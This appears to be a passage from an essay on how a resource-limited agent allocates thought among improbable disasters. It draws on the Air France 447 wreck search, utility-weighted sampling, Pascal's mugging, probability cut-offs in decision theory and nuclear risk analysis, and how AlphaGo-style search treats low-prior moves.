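Suppose $p$ is 0.3. If the agent assumes a detection rate $d$ of 0.9, an empty search lowers the credence to 0.04. If it assumes 0.5, the credence falls only to 0.18. If the search could not have found the thing, $d$ is zero and the credence should stay at 0.3. "We looked and found nothing" is compatible with all three resulting credences.

People can easily overestimate $d$, and repeating the search may not reveal the mistake. Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of being broken, and otherwise finds its target 90% of the time. One empty search should lower a credence of 0.3 to 0.19. A second search with the same detector should lower it only to 0.18, because if the detector was broken the first time, it is still broken. An agent that treated the two searches as independent would arrive at 0.11. Going over a worry twice in the same frame of mind probably has the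 same weakness, since the agent is likely to overlook the same things again.

### The search for Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) recounts the search. French investigators worked out that the wreck must lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried a beacon meant to send out sound underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days, until the batteries should have run out, and heard nothing.

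A sonar search of a different area in August 2009 also failed. In April and May 2010, teams searched a rectangle that oceanographers had recommended after tracing debris and bodies back along the ocean currents. The oceanographers described it as a 95% confidence zone. The teams found nothing there or in the areas to the south and west.

In July 2010 the investigators asked Stone and colleagues to combine all the evidence, including the failed searches. The analysts began by weighting three accounts of where the aircraft might have come down: 35% for an even spread over the whole circle, 35% for the pattern of nine earlier accidents, and 30% for their own reconstruction of the drift. They represented the result as 75,000 possible locations. They then updated every location for each failed search by multiplying its probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there,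 and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

Estimating the detection rates was the hard part. The analysts calculated that the ships had at least a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres, but they knew from experience that such estimates tend to be optimistic, so they used 90% as a maximum. From earlier crashes, they estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. The ships' chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was then 92% if the beacons survived independently, or 72% if they survived or failed together. The analysts thought the second case more likely, gave it three quarters of the weight, and arrived at 77%.

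They were even more cautious about the aircraft and ships that had scanned the surface for almost six days before finding any debris. Such a long failure was unlikely under their model, so they assigned a 70% chance that the surface search had been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us". In effect, this allowed for any unknown error in the detection rate, so even a place where the search should have been certain to succeed kept at least 70% of its weight before rescaling.

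An area with an invented starting probability of 30% shows how much the doubt about the beacons mattered. If both beacons were sure to work, the ships' failure to hear them would lower the probability to 0.4%. With the analysts' 77% chance of detection, it would fall to 9%. If both beacons were dead, it would stay at 30%. The analysts doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that they had failed.

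The new search started near the middle of the circle and found the wreck after one week, on April 3, 2011, about 14,000 feet down. The listening ships had covered that area thoroughly in 2009. A recovered beacon produced no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed. The wreck lay in an area of high probability on the second map.

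Stone and colleagues say that failing to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, the statistician Alan Welsh (2014) is less sure that the method deserves the credit, noting that the earlier searches may have differed more in their information and beliefs than in their technique. A Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties included in it. If the analysts had assumed that the wreck could not be in an area the ships had already covered, the later search would have missed it.

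Welsh seems right about this, and Stone (2014) partly agrees in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*. Stone accepts that such analysis needs careful use, but argues that classical statistics has no framework for combining the necessary judgments. Stone also says it would have been better to calculate the joint probabilities of beacon failure and location than to supply two separate maps. The lack of a signal would then have lowered the probability that the wreck was in the searched area and raised the probability that the beacons had failed. Similarly, when an agent looks for a danger and finds none, it can lower both its credence in the danger and its trust in the way it looked.

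### A record to keep beside each credence

A credence alone does not show whether anyone has examined the possibility, or how well. An agent could also record how much time or computation has gone into the question, how it arrived at the number, and how far more work might shift it. If there was a search, the agent would include the detection rate and what could have made the search fail.

For an improbable disaster, the last entry is useful when it gives the chance that the credence would rise enough to change the decision, as with resilience.

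| Possibility | Credence | Effort spent | Method | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the old model of boiler | 1 in 10,000 | A million inspections | Counting leaks | Almost none |
| Leak in the new model | 1 in 10,000 | Very little | Judgment about the design | 1% chance of rising to 1 in 100 |
| Smouldering wire | 1 in 10,000 | None | Default | 3% chance of rising to 16 in 10,000 if the householder tries to recall five clues |
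| Wreck in an area where the ships listened | 9% | 31 days, two ships | Listening for beacons, with a 77% detection rate | Would return to 30% if the beacons were dead |
| Leak in the tenant's boiler | 1 in 1,000 | None | Default | Unknown |

The first three rows have the same credence, and only the other columns show which ones might be worth examining further. The row for the wreck shows that a credence can still be fragile after a lot of effort if all that effort relied on one method.

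The tenant's row shows that the entry for expected movement can be unreliable. A tenant who hasn't thought about the boiler can't know how likely their credence is to rise. Expected movement is itself a credence, and it can be just as unexamined as the one it describes. The entry for effort is more reliable, because the tenant can tell that they have spent no time on the boiler without working out anything about boilers. The record also needs a row for "something else", because possibilities nobody has thought of can't have their own rows. The effort entry for that row is the time spent trying to add possibilities to the list.

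## Deciding which improbable disasters deserve thought

The tenant's record shows that nobody has spent any time on the boiler. A full record would show the same for thousands of other possibilities, from a cracked chimney to a leaking gas main, and the tenant has only one evening. To choose among them, the tenant has to consider the stakes, meaning how much worse things go if the tenant ignores a possibility that turns out to be real.

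An agent must give stakes enough weight to notice possible disasters, but if it gives them full weight, it may think only about the most extravagant threat anyone has made to it.

### Imagining the worst more often than it happens

Many people judge a risky act by imagining a few ways it could turn out. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) shows that this works badly if an agent imagines each outcome only as often as it would happen. The paper's example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver. Playing brings a thrill worth 1 unit with probability 5/6 and death, worth minus a billion units, with probability 1/6. An agent that imagines $n$ outcomes fails to think of death with probability $(5/6)^n$, so it must imagine 51 outcomes to refuse the game 99.99% of the time.

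Most disasters are much less likely than one in six. Suppose an act has a one in a million chance of losing a billion units, and otherwise gains or loses at most 1 unit. The expected loss is about 1,000 units, so the agent should refuse. But if the agent imagines $n$ outcomes, the probability that none of them is the disaster is $(1 - 10^{-6})^n$, which falls to one half only when $n$ is nearly 700,000.

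The remedy is to imagine important outcomes more often than they would happen, and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $p(o)$ be the probability of outcome $o$, $q(o)$ the probability that the agent imagines it on a given draw, and $\Delta u(o)$ how much better or worse off the agent would be than if it had declined the act. After $s$ draws, the agent estimates the expected gain as

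$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j \, \Delta u(o_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p(o_j)}{q(o_j)}$$

An outcome that comes to mind ten times too often therefore gets a tenth of the weight. With few draws, the estimate can still vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Its variance is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s} \sum_o \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)} \left(\Delta u(o) - E[\Delta u]\right)^2$$

As with the square-root rule, the sum is smallest when a little extra attention would reduce it at the same rate for every outcome. Here that rate is $p(o)^2(\Delta u(o) - E[\Delta u])^2/q(o)^2$, so

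$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\left|\Delta u(o) - E[\Delta u]\right|$$

An outcome's share of attention is thus proportional to its probability times its distance from the average result, $E[\Delta u]$. The agent can't apply this formula directly, because that average is what it wants to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest substituting the average result of similar past decisions, or zero if the agent has no such experience. They call this method utility-weighted sampling.

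With zero as the substitute, all but about five in a billion draws in Russian roulette go to death. The one-in-a-million disaster has a weight of 1,000, and everything else together has a weight of at most 1, so the disaster gets at least 99.9% of the draws. In both cases, a single draw is nearly always enough for the agent to refuse.

A single draw estimates the size of the risk very poorly, though. With only one draw, the weight cancels out, so the estimate is the value of the imagined outcome. For the one in a million disaster, that is a loss of a billion units instead of the expected loss of 1,000. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because it shrinks faster than the variance as the number of draws grows. That argument is about many draws, and with one draw the method works only because the estimate has the right sign.

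The size of the estimate matters if avoiding the risk means giving up a lot. Suppose a precaution would take away 5,000 units and the expected loss from the disaster is 1,000. The precaution isn't worth taking, but an agent that had imagined only the disaster would estimate a loss of a billion and take it. If ordinary outcomes gain 1 unit, one of them comes up about once in every thousand draws, and the estimate stays at a billion until then. Getting the size roughly right therefore takes thousands of draws, which is still far fewer than representative sampling would need.

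The agent also seems to need the probability and value of every outcome before it can decide which to imagine. Lieder and colleagues propose that memory determines which outcomes come to mind. Each experience leaves a trace, which is stronger and easier to recall the more the experience differed from what the person expected. For a gambler, one win of $1,000 might come to mind about as readily as 1,345 losses of $1. This explanation fits car crashes and jackpots better than carbon monoxide leaks, since a tenant who has never come across a leak has no memory of one.

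### How people sample rare and extreme events

Lieder and colleagues tested the idea by asking 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The 78 who passed attention checks tended to overestimate the more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated headaches by 4%. But the extreme events also tended to be rare, and people may overestimate anything rare.

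An earlier experiment by Madan and colleagues distinguishes between the two explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between doors. One door gave 40 points or nothing, and another took away 40 points or nothing, each with even chances. The large gains and losses came to mind first more often than the zeros, and participants judged them more frequent, although they occurred equally often. Utility-weighted sampling predicts this pattern, though it often predicts a stronger effect than people show.

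The model also predicted choices in 60 gambles from a forecasting competition fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88. Two rival models reached 0.92 and had less than half the squared error, but their designers had fitted them to known patterns of behavior, while Lieder and colleagues derived theirs from a principle. The number of imagined outcomes that best fit the data was 2, 4 or 10, depending on the experiment. The evidence that extreme events are easier to remember seems good, but the evidence that people follow this particular formula is weaker.

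People also oversample rare outcomes when the stakes are equal. In an experiment from *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (Cao and Scheibehenne, 2025), participants saw a chart of a product's star ratings and estimated the average "positivity score" of its reviews. They could click on any of the five bars to see the score of one review with that rating. Each participant had either 10 or 20 clicks per product and could earn up to £8 for accuracy. The researchers analysed data from 145 people.

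Participants spent 11% of their clicks on the one-star bar when only 1% of the reviews had one star, and 12% on the five-star bar when only 1% had five stars. They partly corrected for this, but their estimates in these lopsided charts were still off by an average of 9.3%.

Cao and Scheibehenne think participants wanted to see the full range of scores. The extremity of the ratings is a less likely explanation, because participants did not favour the end bars when all five ratings were equally common. The data fit a model in which people divide about half their clicks equally among the bars and the rest according to the percentages, which would give the rarest bar about 10.7% of the clicks. Clicking once on every bar can't fully explain the result, because people with 20 clicks gave the rarest bar about a tenth of them, and one click would be only 5%.

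The chart showed participants every possibility, with a button for each. The tenant has no such chart, so a general interest in rare outcomes may not help with a leak that never comes to mind. Cao and Scheibehenne note that people may play down a danger they have little experience of, such as lightning compared with terrorism, which gets far more media coverage.

### Attention without evidence

An agent can also spend thought on a possibility that nobody had good reason to raise. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines a murder in a town of a million people where the police have no clues. One detective, without accusing anyone, suggests that they consider whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Ln. did it, since it could have been him.

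Yudkowsky considers this a fallacy, because most of the evidence needed to identify a culprit is used just to get down to a few suspects. One bit of evidence halves the number of candidates. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, it takes 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only 4 more to have a better than even chance of picking the right one. The detective in the murder case has none of the roughly 17 bits needed to reduce a million residents to ten suspects.

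The harm comes when new evidence arrives. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy, and only one of the three, Snodgrass, has brown hair. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Snodgrass, in effect leaving out the catch-all hypothesis that the killer is someone they haven't named. If 400,000 residents have brown hair, the probability that he is the killer should rise only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 400,000.

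Yudkowsky concludes that a hypothesis needs evidence in its favour before anyone raises it. This rule seems right for the murder, because without clues every resident is equally likely to be guilty and equally worth catching. But it is too strict for disasters, because a deadly possibility can deserve thought before a trivial one even if the evidence for both is equally weak.

Thinking about the deadlier possibility is harmless as long as doing so does not raise one's credence in it. But Yudkowsky has a point when he says that people find this hard and tend to treat whatever they have been thinking about as a serious possibility.

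### Pascal's mugging

If high stakes can justify thinking about a possibility without evidence for it, anyone can get attention for a claim by naming high enough stakes. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. That number is larger than 3↑↑↑3, which is itself a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

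Yudkowsky considered an agent that halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. If someone threatened to harm an enormous number of people unless the agent handed over money, the agent would give the threat a tiny probability. But a short program can describe an enormous number, so the probability would not be small enough to offset the number of victims. The threat would outweigh everything else the agent cared about, and the agent would hand over the money. Yudkowsky found it unreasonable to "focus my entire attention on the magic-bearing possible worlds", but could not say which principle forbids it.

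*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Losing the wallet would be as bad for Pascal as losing one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

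Utility-weighted sampling helps an agent notice a one in a million disaster, but it would make Pascal's position worse. The mugger's magical reward has a weight of 100 and the loss of the wallet a weight of about 1, so about 99% of the outcomes Pascal imagined would involve magic. If the mugger promised a thousand times as much, that share would rise to 99.999%.

However, giving the mugger attention is a different mistake from giving him money. A householder who suspects a smouldering wire can check whether a socket is warm, but however long he thinks, Pascal won't find anything that a real magician would say and a liar wouldn't, so more thought could not change his decision. An agent that maximizes expected utility should therefore pay the mugger, and an agent that has some other reason to refuse should refuse, but neither should spend much thought on it.

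One reply is that the possibilities cancel out. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argues that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering in some hidden world but could just as easily prevent it, so nobody needs to worry about typing it. Another commenter answers that people keep their word more often than they would by chance, so the mugger's threat does make one outcome slightly more likely. With stakes this large, even that slight difference is enough to determine which choice has the higher expected value.

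Another reply is that bigger promises are less believable. Bostrom's Pascal gives this reply early on, when he doubts that the mugger has enough money to pay the promised 2,000 times the contents of his wallet. The reply works in general only if the probability that a promise will be kept falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and Yudkowsky's simplicity-based probabilities don't fall that fast.

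Pascal could also distrust his own number. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, the deal would only break even, and no one can tell by introspection whether a credence should be 1 in 10 quadrillion or a hundred times smaller. He hasn't examined his estimate, and thinking about it more wouldn't improve it much. This is a good reason to doubt the calculation, though his estimate could just as easily be too low as too high.

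The overview essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* discusses several other ways to avoid handing over the wallet, including a limit on how valuable any outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more than 1 quadrillion happy days to Pascal, the promise would be worth at most a tenth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. Another way is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off, which appeals to a bounded agent because it saves thought as well as money.

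### The case for a cut-off

The idea of a cut-off came from a gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds £1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and someone who went by expected value would pay any price to play. Yet a person who paid £1,000 would lose money 511 times out of 512.

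In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses of the St. Petersburg game count, and the game is worth £13. The naturalist Buffon later defended a similar rule. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who maximize expected utility when very small probabilities are involved will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Monton would ignore such probabilities whatever the stakes.

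Ignoring every risk below a fixed probability, whatever the stakes, has odd results. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that a person who does this is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the person would not pay a penny to reduce their chance of death from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 billion. They also would not care how bad the ignored outcomes were.

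Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that the alternatives have serious problems too. In an invented example, an agent is certain to get a prize, and someone repeatedly offers to multiply the prize by a million in exchange for a 1% relative cut in the chance of getting it. Each trade looks excellent, but after 917 of them the chance of winning is just under 1 in 10,000.

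An agent that accepts every trade is reckless, since it gives up a guaranteed prize for a tiny chance of an enormous one. An agent that ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 refuses the 917th trade, however large the new prize, even though that trade barely lowers the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. A third agent could approve of every trade and still prefer the original prize to the final gamble, but its preferences would be inconsistent. Beckstead and Thomas describe the same choice for bad outcomes, where a timid agent may accept an arbitrarily worse disaster in return for a tiny reduction in its probability.

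Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off does not necessarily mean ignoring every unlikely catastrophe. According to an Effective Altruism Forum summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without undermining longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Kosonen rejects the argument that threats to humanity's survival are too improbable to count. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off can depend on the period over which it is measured. A risk of 1 in 100,000 each year is below a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, but over a century it adds up to about 1 in 1,000, which is above the cut-off.

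This debate mostly assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and only has to decide how to act on them. A bounded agent would apply a probability cut-off earlier, when deciding what to think about. A tenant who ignored every risk they put below 1 in 500 would ignore the boiler, and never find out that their estimate was far too low. A cut-off saves the most effort when nobody has examined the probabilities, but that is also when it is least safe.

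### Splitting a risk until it disappears

The risk that adds up over a century is one example of a more general problem. Suppose a machine can fail in 1,000 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the chance that it fails is 1 in 100. An agent that ignores any possibility less likely than 1 in 10,000 will treat the machine as perfectly safe if it considers each way separately, but not if it lists "the machine fails" as a single possibility. If a failure would cost £1 million, the agent with the longer list ignores an expected loss of £10,000 merely because its list is more detailed.

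Barrington argues that any rule for ignoring small probabilities has this problem. The problem also affects good outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number. If the largest prize is $99,998, each of the 100,000 possible results has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The average prize is nearly $50,000, but an agent with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 would ignore every result and see no reason to play.

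*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining neighbouring outcomes before applying the cut-off. This works well for Pruss's game, where prizes of $40,000 and $40,001 are neighbours. The machine's failures are harder to group. An agent deciding what to think about can reasonably group failures that a single check could reveal or a single precaution could prevent, because it is choosing among checks and precautions.

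Tail discounting does not require choosing groups. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, up to a small total probability at each end. In Pruss's game, it would remove about ten results from each end and leave the average almost unchanged. It would also count the machine's failure, because the 1,000 ways of failing lead to the same outcome and together have a probability of 1 in 100.

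Cibinel (2023) argues that tail discounting and other precise versions of the idea either sometimes let tiny probabilities of huge payoffs dominate, as expected utility does, or produce circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the cut-off change with the context doesn't solve the problem.

Tail discounting has another drawback for a bounded agent. To know that the failures add up to 1 in 100, someone has to find them and add up their probabilities, which is the work the cut-off was supposed to save. The agent needs a way to estimate the total probability of the possibilities it ignores without examining each one.

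### How nuclear analysts discard small risks

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents face this problem. Their software looks for minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause an accident, such as a power cut together with the failure of every backup generator. Choi (2010) explains in *An Extrapolation Method for Estimating Truncation Errors in PSAs* that a power plant has too many of these for a computer to list with the time and memory available. Analysts therefore discard combinations whose probability is below a cut-off, which they call truncation.

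Analysts then check whether the cut-off was low enough. Under the American standard that Choi cites, they lower it by a factor of ten, recalculate the total risk, and repeat. They can stop once the changes in the total are getting smaller and the latest is below 5%. Because they check the total, they can catch many small risks that would each seem negligible.

An analysis can pass the test and still miss much of the risk. At Shin-Wolsong, a South Korean plant, Choi fitted a curve in which each tenfold reduction added about half as much risk as the one before. If that pattern continues, the missing risk is about as large as the last increase. If each step instead added nine tenths as much as the one before, the changes would still shrink, but a final change of 5% would leave another 45% missing. Choi's method extends the fitted curve to estimate the missing risk. Jung, Yang and Ha had earlier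 built such estimates into a program for analysing these failures, in *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis* (2005).

Choi re-evaluated 11 studies of South Korean plants. Nine had reported a total within 1.5% of the corrected figure, but the other two had reported only about 91% and 90% of it. Both had discarded combinations expected to occur less than once in 100 billion years. Studies of two other plants used the same cut-off and lost less than 2% of the total, so a cut-off that is safe for one plant may not be safe for another.

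At Shin-Wolsong, one of the two plants with large errors, the total risk of core damage was a little under 8 in a million per year. The cut-off was therefore almost a million times smaller than the total, yet the discarded combinations still made up about a tenth of the risk. The calculation must have left out tens of thousands of combinations that each looked safe to ignore.

Analysts can also give the small combinations a cheap estimate instead of dropping them. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026), in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, describe software that calculates the largest contributors carefully and covers the rest with a simple upper bound:

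$$1 - \prod_i (1 - P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of the $i$th combination. For 1,000 independent failures at 1 in 100,000 each, the formula gives 0.995%, close to the simple total of 1%. The calculation takes almost no effort, and an agent that got this answer would know that the pile deserved a closer look. The formula can overstate the risk when combinations have failures in common, but for deciding what to examine, that is usually a better error than zero.

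This method works less well for strong earthquakes, because one earthquake can damage many parts of a plant at once. Many combinations then become likely, so the careful calculation can need more memory than the computer has, and the software has to use the crude formula for more of them. Bäckström and colleagues get a tighter estimate by grouping the smaller combinations into modules and including these in the careful calculation. A rough total may be good enough when core damage is very likely anyway, but it makes safety measures harder to compare.

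A cut-off can also become too high as everything else gets safer. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues at the nuclear company Westinghouse report that analyses of older plants typically left out external hazards that contributed less than 1 in a million per year to the risk of core damage. Newer designs usually have at least ten times less risk from internal failures. If that risk fell from 1 in 100,000 per year to 1 in a million, a hazard just below the old cut-off would go from about a tenth of the internal risk to nearly equal to it.

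The analysts' test can be tried on the earlier examples. The table shows what an agent counts at each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Chance that the machine fails | Value of the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | £9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | £13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | £16 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | £19 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | £23 |

The machine's total is the same in the first two rows, so an agent that stopped there would conclude that nothing was missing. It has to go at least one step further to find the failures. Going further still would not find a failure that nobody had included in the model.

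The value of the St. Petersburg game rises by £3 or £4 at each step, without limit. Pascal's mugging is even worse, because a less likely threat can come with stakes that are more than proportionally greater. A low enough cut-off saves computation and leaves the answer almost unchanged for the machine or the reactor, but every cut-off changes the answer for the game and the mugger. An agent that uses one there has to defend it as a view about which risks are worth taking.

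## Checking where an AI system's probabilities send its search

Many game-playing programs have a policy, which gives each possible move a probability and so guides which branches the program explores. The program can count every line of play it examines, so anyone who can run it can check how these probabilities affect where computation goes.

The best-known example is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go and comes from the AI company DeepMind. Silver (2016) explains how it searches. Starting from the current position, AlphaGo follows a sequence of moves until it reaches the edge of what it has already explored. It estimates who will win from there and uses the result to update its estimate for every move in the sequence. Each pass of this kind is called a simulation. At each step within the explored part, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest score:

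$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P$ is the move's prior, the probability that the policy gives it before any search. The search has tried this move $n$ times and all the moves in the position $N$ times in total. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. DeepMind set it to 5 for AlphaGo's 2015 match against Fan Hui, the European champion.

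### How long an unlikely move has to wait

The second term of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits. After 10,000 simulations from a position, an untried move with a prior of 0.1 would have a bonus of 50, which no difference in $Q$ could outweigh, so in practice the search tries such a move almost at once. With a prior of 0.0001, the bonus is only 0.05, and another move with a slightly better average result can beat it.

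How long the search takes to try the unlikely move also depends on the initial value the program gives untried moves. The table shows a simple case in which a single leading move has all the rest of the prior. In the last column, the untried move's initial value is set 0.4 below the leading move's, which is equivalent to a chance of winning 20 percentage points lower.

| Prior | Bonus after 10,000 simulations | Simulations before the first try, starting level | Simulations before the first try, starting 0.4 behind |
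|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 100 | 220 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 8,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 660,000 |

If a move starts with the same $Q$ as the others, the search first visits it after about $1/P$ simulations, as it would if it divided visits in proportion to the priors. If every move kept the same $Q$, the search would divide its visits almost exactly that way. But if the move starts with a lower $Q$, its bonus has to make up the difference, and the bonus grows only with the square root of the number of simulations. For very small priors, a prior ten times lower therefore makes the wait for a first visit nearly a hundred times longer.

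A misleading first try can cause a second long wait. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) reports that this kind of search often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move after a bad early evaluation. The paper gives no single figure, but the formula gives the wait for specific cases. If a move's first try is evaluated as a certain loss and the leading move's average is 0.4, the move gets its second try after about 3,500 simulations if its prior is 0.01, and after 31 million if its prior is 0.0001.

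When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few lucky simulations can distort an average. An improbable move may therefore show good results too late to be chosen, since it has to pass the most visited move in visits as well as in value. However, AlphaGo searches for longer if the most visited move and the move with the best average differ.

Neglecting low-probability moves usually helps the search. Silver tested a version of AlphaGo that took its priors from a simpler set of patterns instead of its neural network. It was rated 2,077, only a little above the best rival programs, compared with 2,890 for the version that used the network. Good priors also let AlphaGo ignore most positions, so it examined thousands of times fewer in its match against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

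AlphaGo's priors estimate how likely a strong human is to play each move, which is not quite the same as how likely the move is to be best. DeepMind trained the policy to predict the human's move in about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. A prior of 0.0001 thus means that a strong human would hardly ever play the move. The search uses this as evidence that the move is bad, which is often but not always correct.

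### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players ever, four games to one. According to Google, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. AlphaGo played it and won the game. AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most, so if Google's figure was close to the prior the search used, the results of the simulations must have outweighed a very low prior.

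In the fourth game, Lee played a move whose probability Google also put at 1 in 10,000. His move 78 wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo's reply was a mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation" around move 87, as 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reported. In another tweet, reprinted in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, Hassabis explained that by "realisation" he meant the output of AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who will win. The network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and plunged at move 87. Lee won the game. According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, called off the next day's sightseeing so the team could look for the fault.

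The low prior can explain only part of the loss. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread from 2016, argued that AlphaGo had a stronger reply. Another player in the thread, Uberdude, suggested why the program might have missed it. AlphaGo keeps the part of its search that follows from the move its opponent plays, so it starts with a lot of analysis after an expected move but very little after one with a prior of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo still took only about its usual minute to reply.

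This guess by people outside DeepMind is plausible but limited, because the wedge's prior no longer mattered once Lee had played it. AlphaGo then spent its full minute searching positions that followed from the wedge, and the result depended on the priors of AlphaGo's replies and on the value network.

In the thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover reported that Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, had discussed the mistake in a talk in June 2016 and said the team had fixed it. According to another player's notes in the same thread, Huang presented two possible explanations as questions on a slide. The right answer may have been too deep in the tree, or the value network may have been weak, with too few similar positions in its training data. Both concern how AlphaGo judged the position after the wedge. The value network's estimate also stayed high for several moves after the wedge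 was played, when AlphaGo no longer needed to foresee it. Misjudged positions therefore seem the larger cause, although the public remarks don't settle this.

Silver later called persistent holes in AlphaGo's evaluation of positions "delusions". In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he recalls collecting 100 positions that produced them. AlphaZero, a successor that learned from games against itself, eventually judged all 100 correctly without any training aimed at them. He doesn't say whether the position after move 78 was among those 100.

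A Go program can get 100 known positions right and still have other weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human. Their program beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat. It got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way. Having KataGo search more made the attack less reliable but did not stop it.

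KataGo misjudged the ring even when its search reached it, so extra simulations often produced the same wrong evaluation. If KataGo had only given the dangerous line too low a prior, enough extra search should have found it. The ships that listened for Air France 447's beacons similarly covered the right area, but the beacons were probably silent.

### When attention trains the next prior

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, learns its priors from its own searches, whereas AlphaGo learned its priors from human games. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela plays training games against itself, and the policy, which produces the priors, learns to match each move's share of the search's visits. Leela's prior is therefore a forecast of how the search will divide its computation. The constitutive reading, on which a credence is a share of attention, fails for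 people in general but comes close to describing this program.

It also gives Leela a version of the tenant's loop. If a good move has a tiny prior, the search may never try it. Its share of the visits is then zero, so training lowers its prior further, and later searches are even less likely to try it.

Developers break the loop by adding random noise to the priors in training games. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used

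$$P = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,\eta$$

where $p$ is the policy's own probability for a move and $\eta$ is the move's share of the noise. The shares of the noise add up to 1 across all the moves, but most are close to zero. On an empty board with 361 possible moves, about seven moves get more than 0.01 from the noise in any one search, and most get almost nothing.

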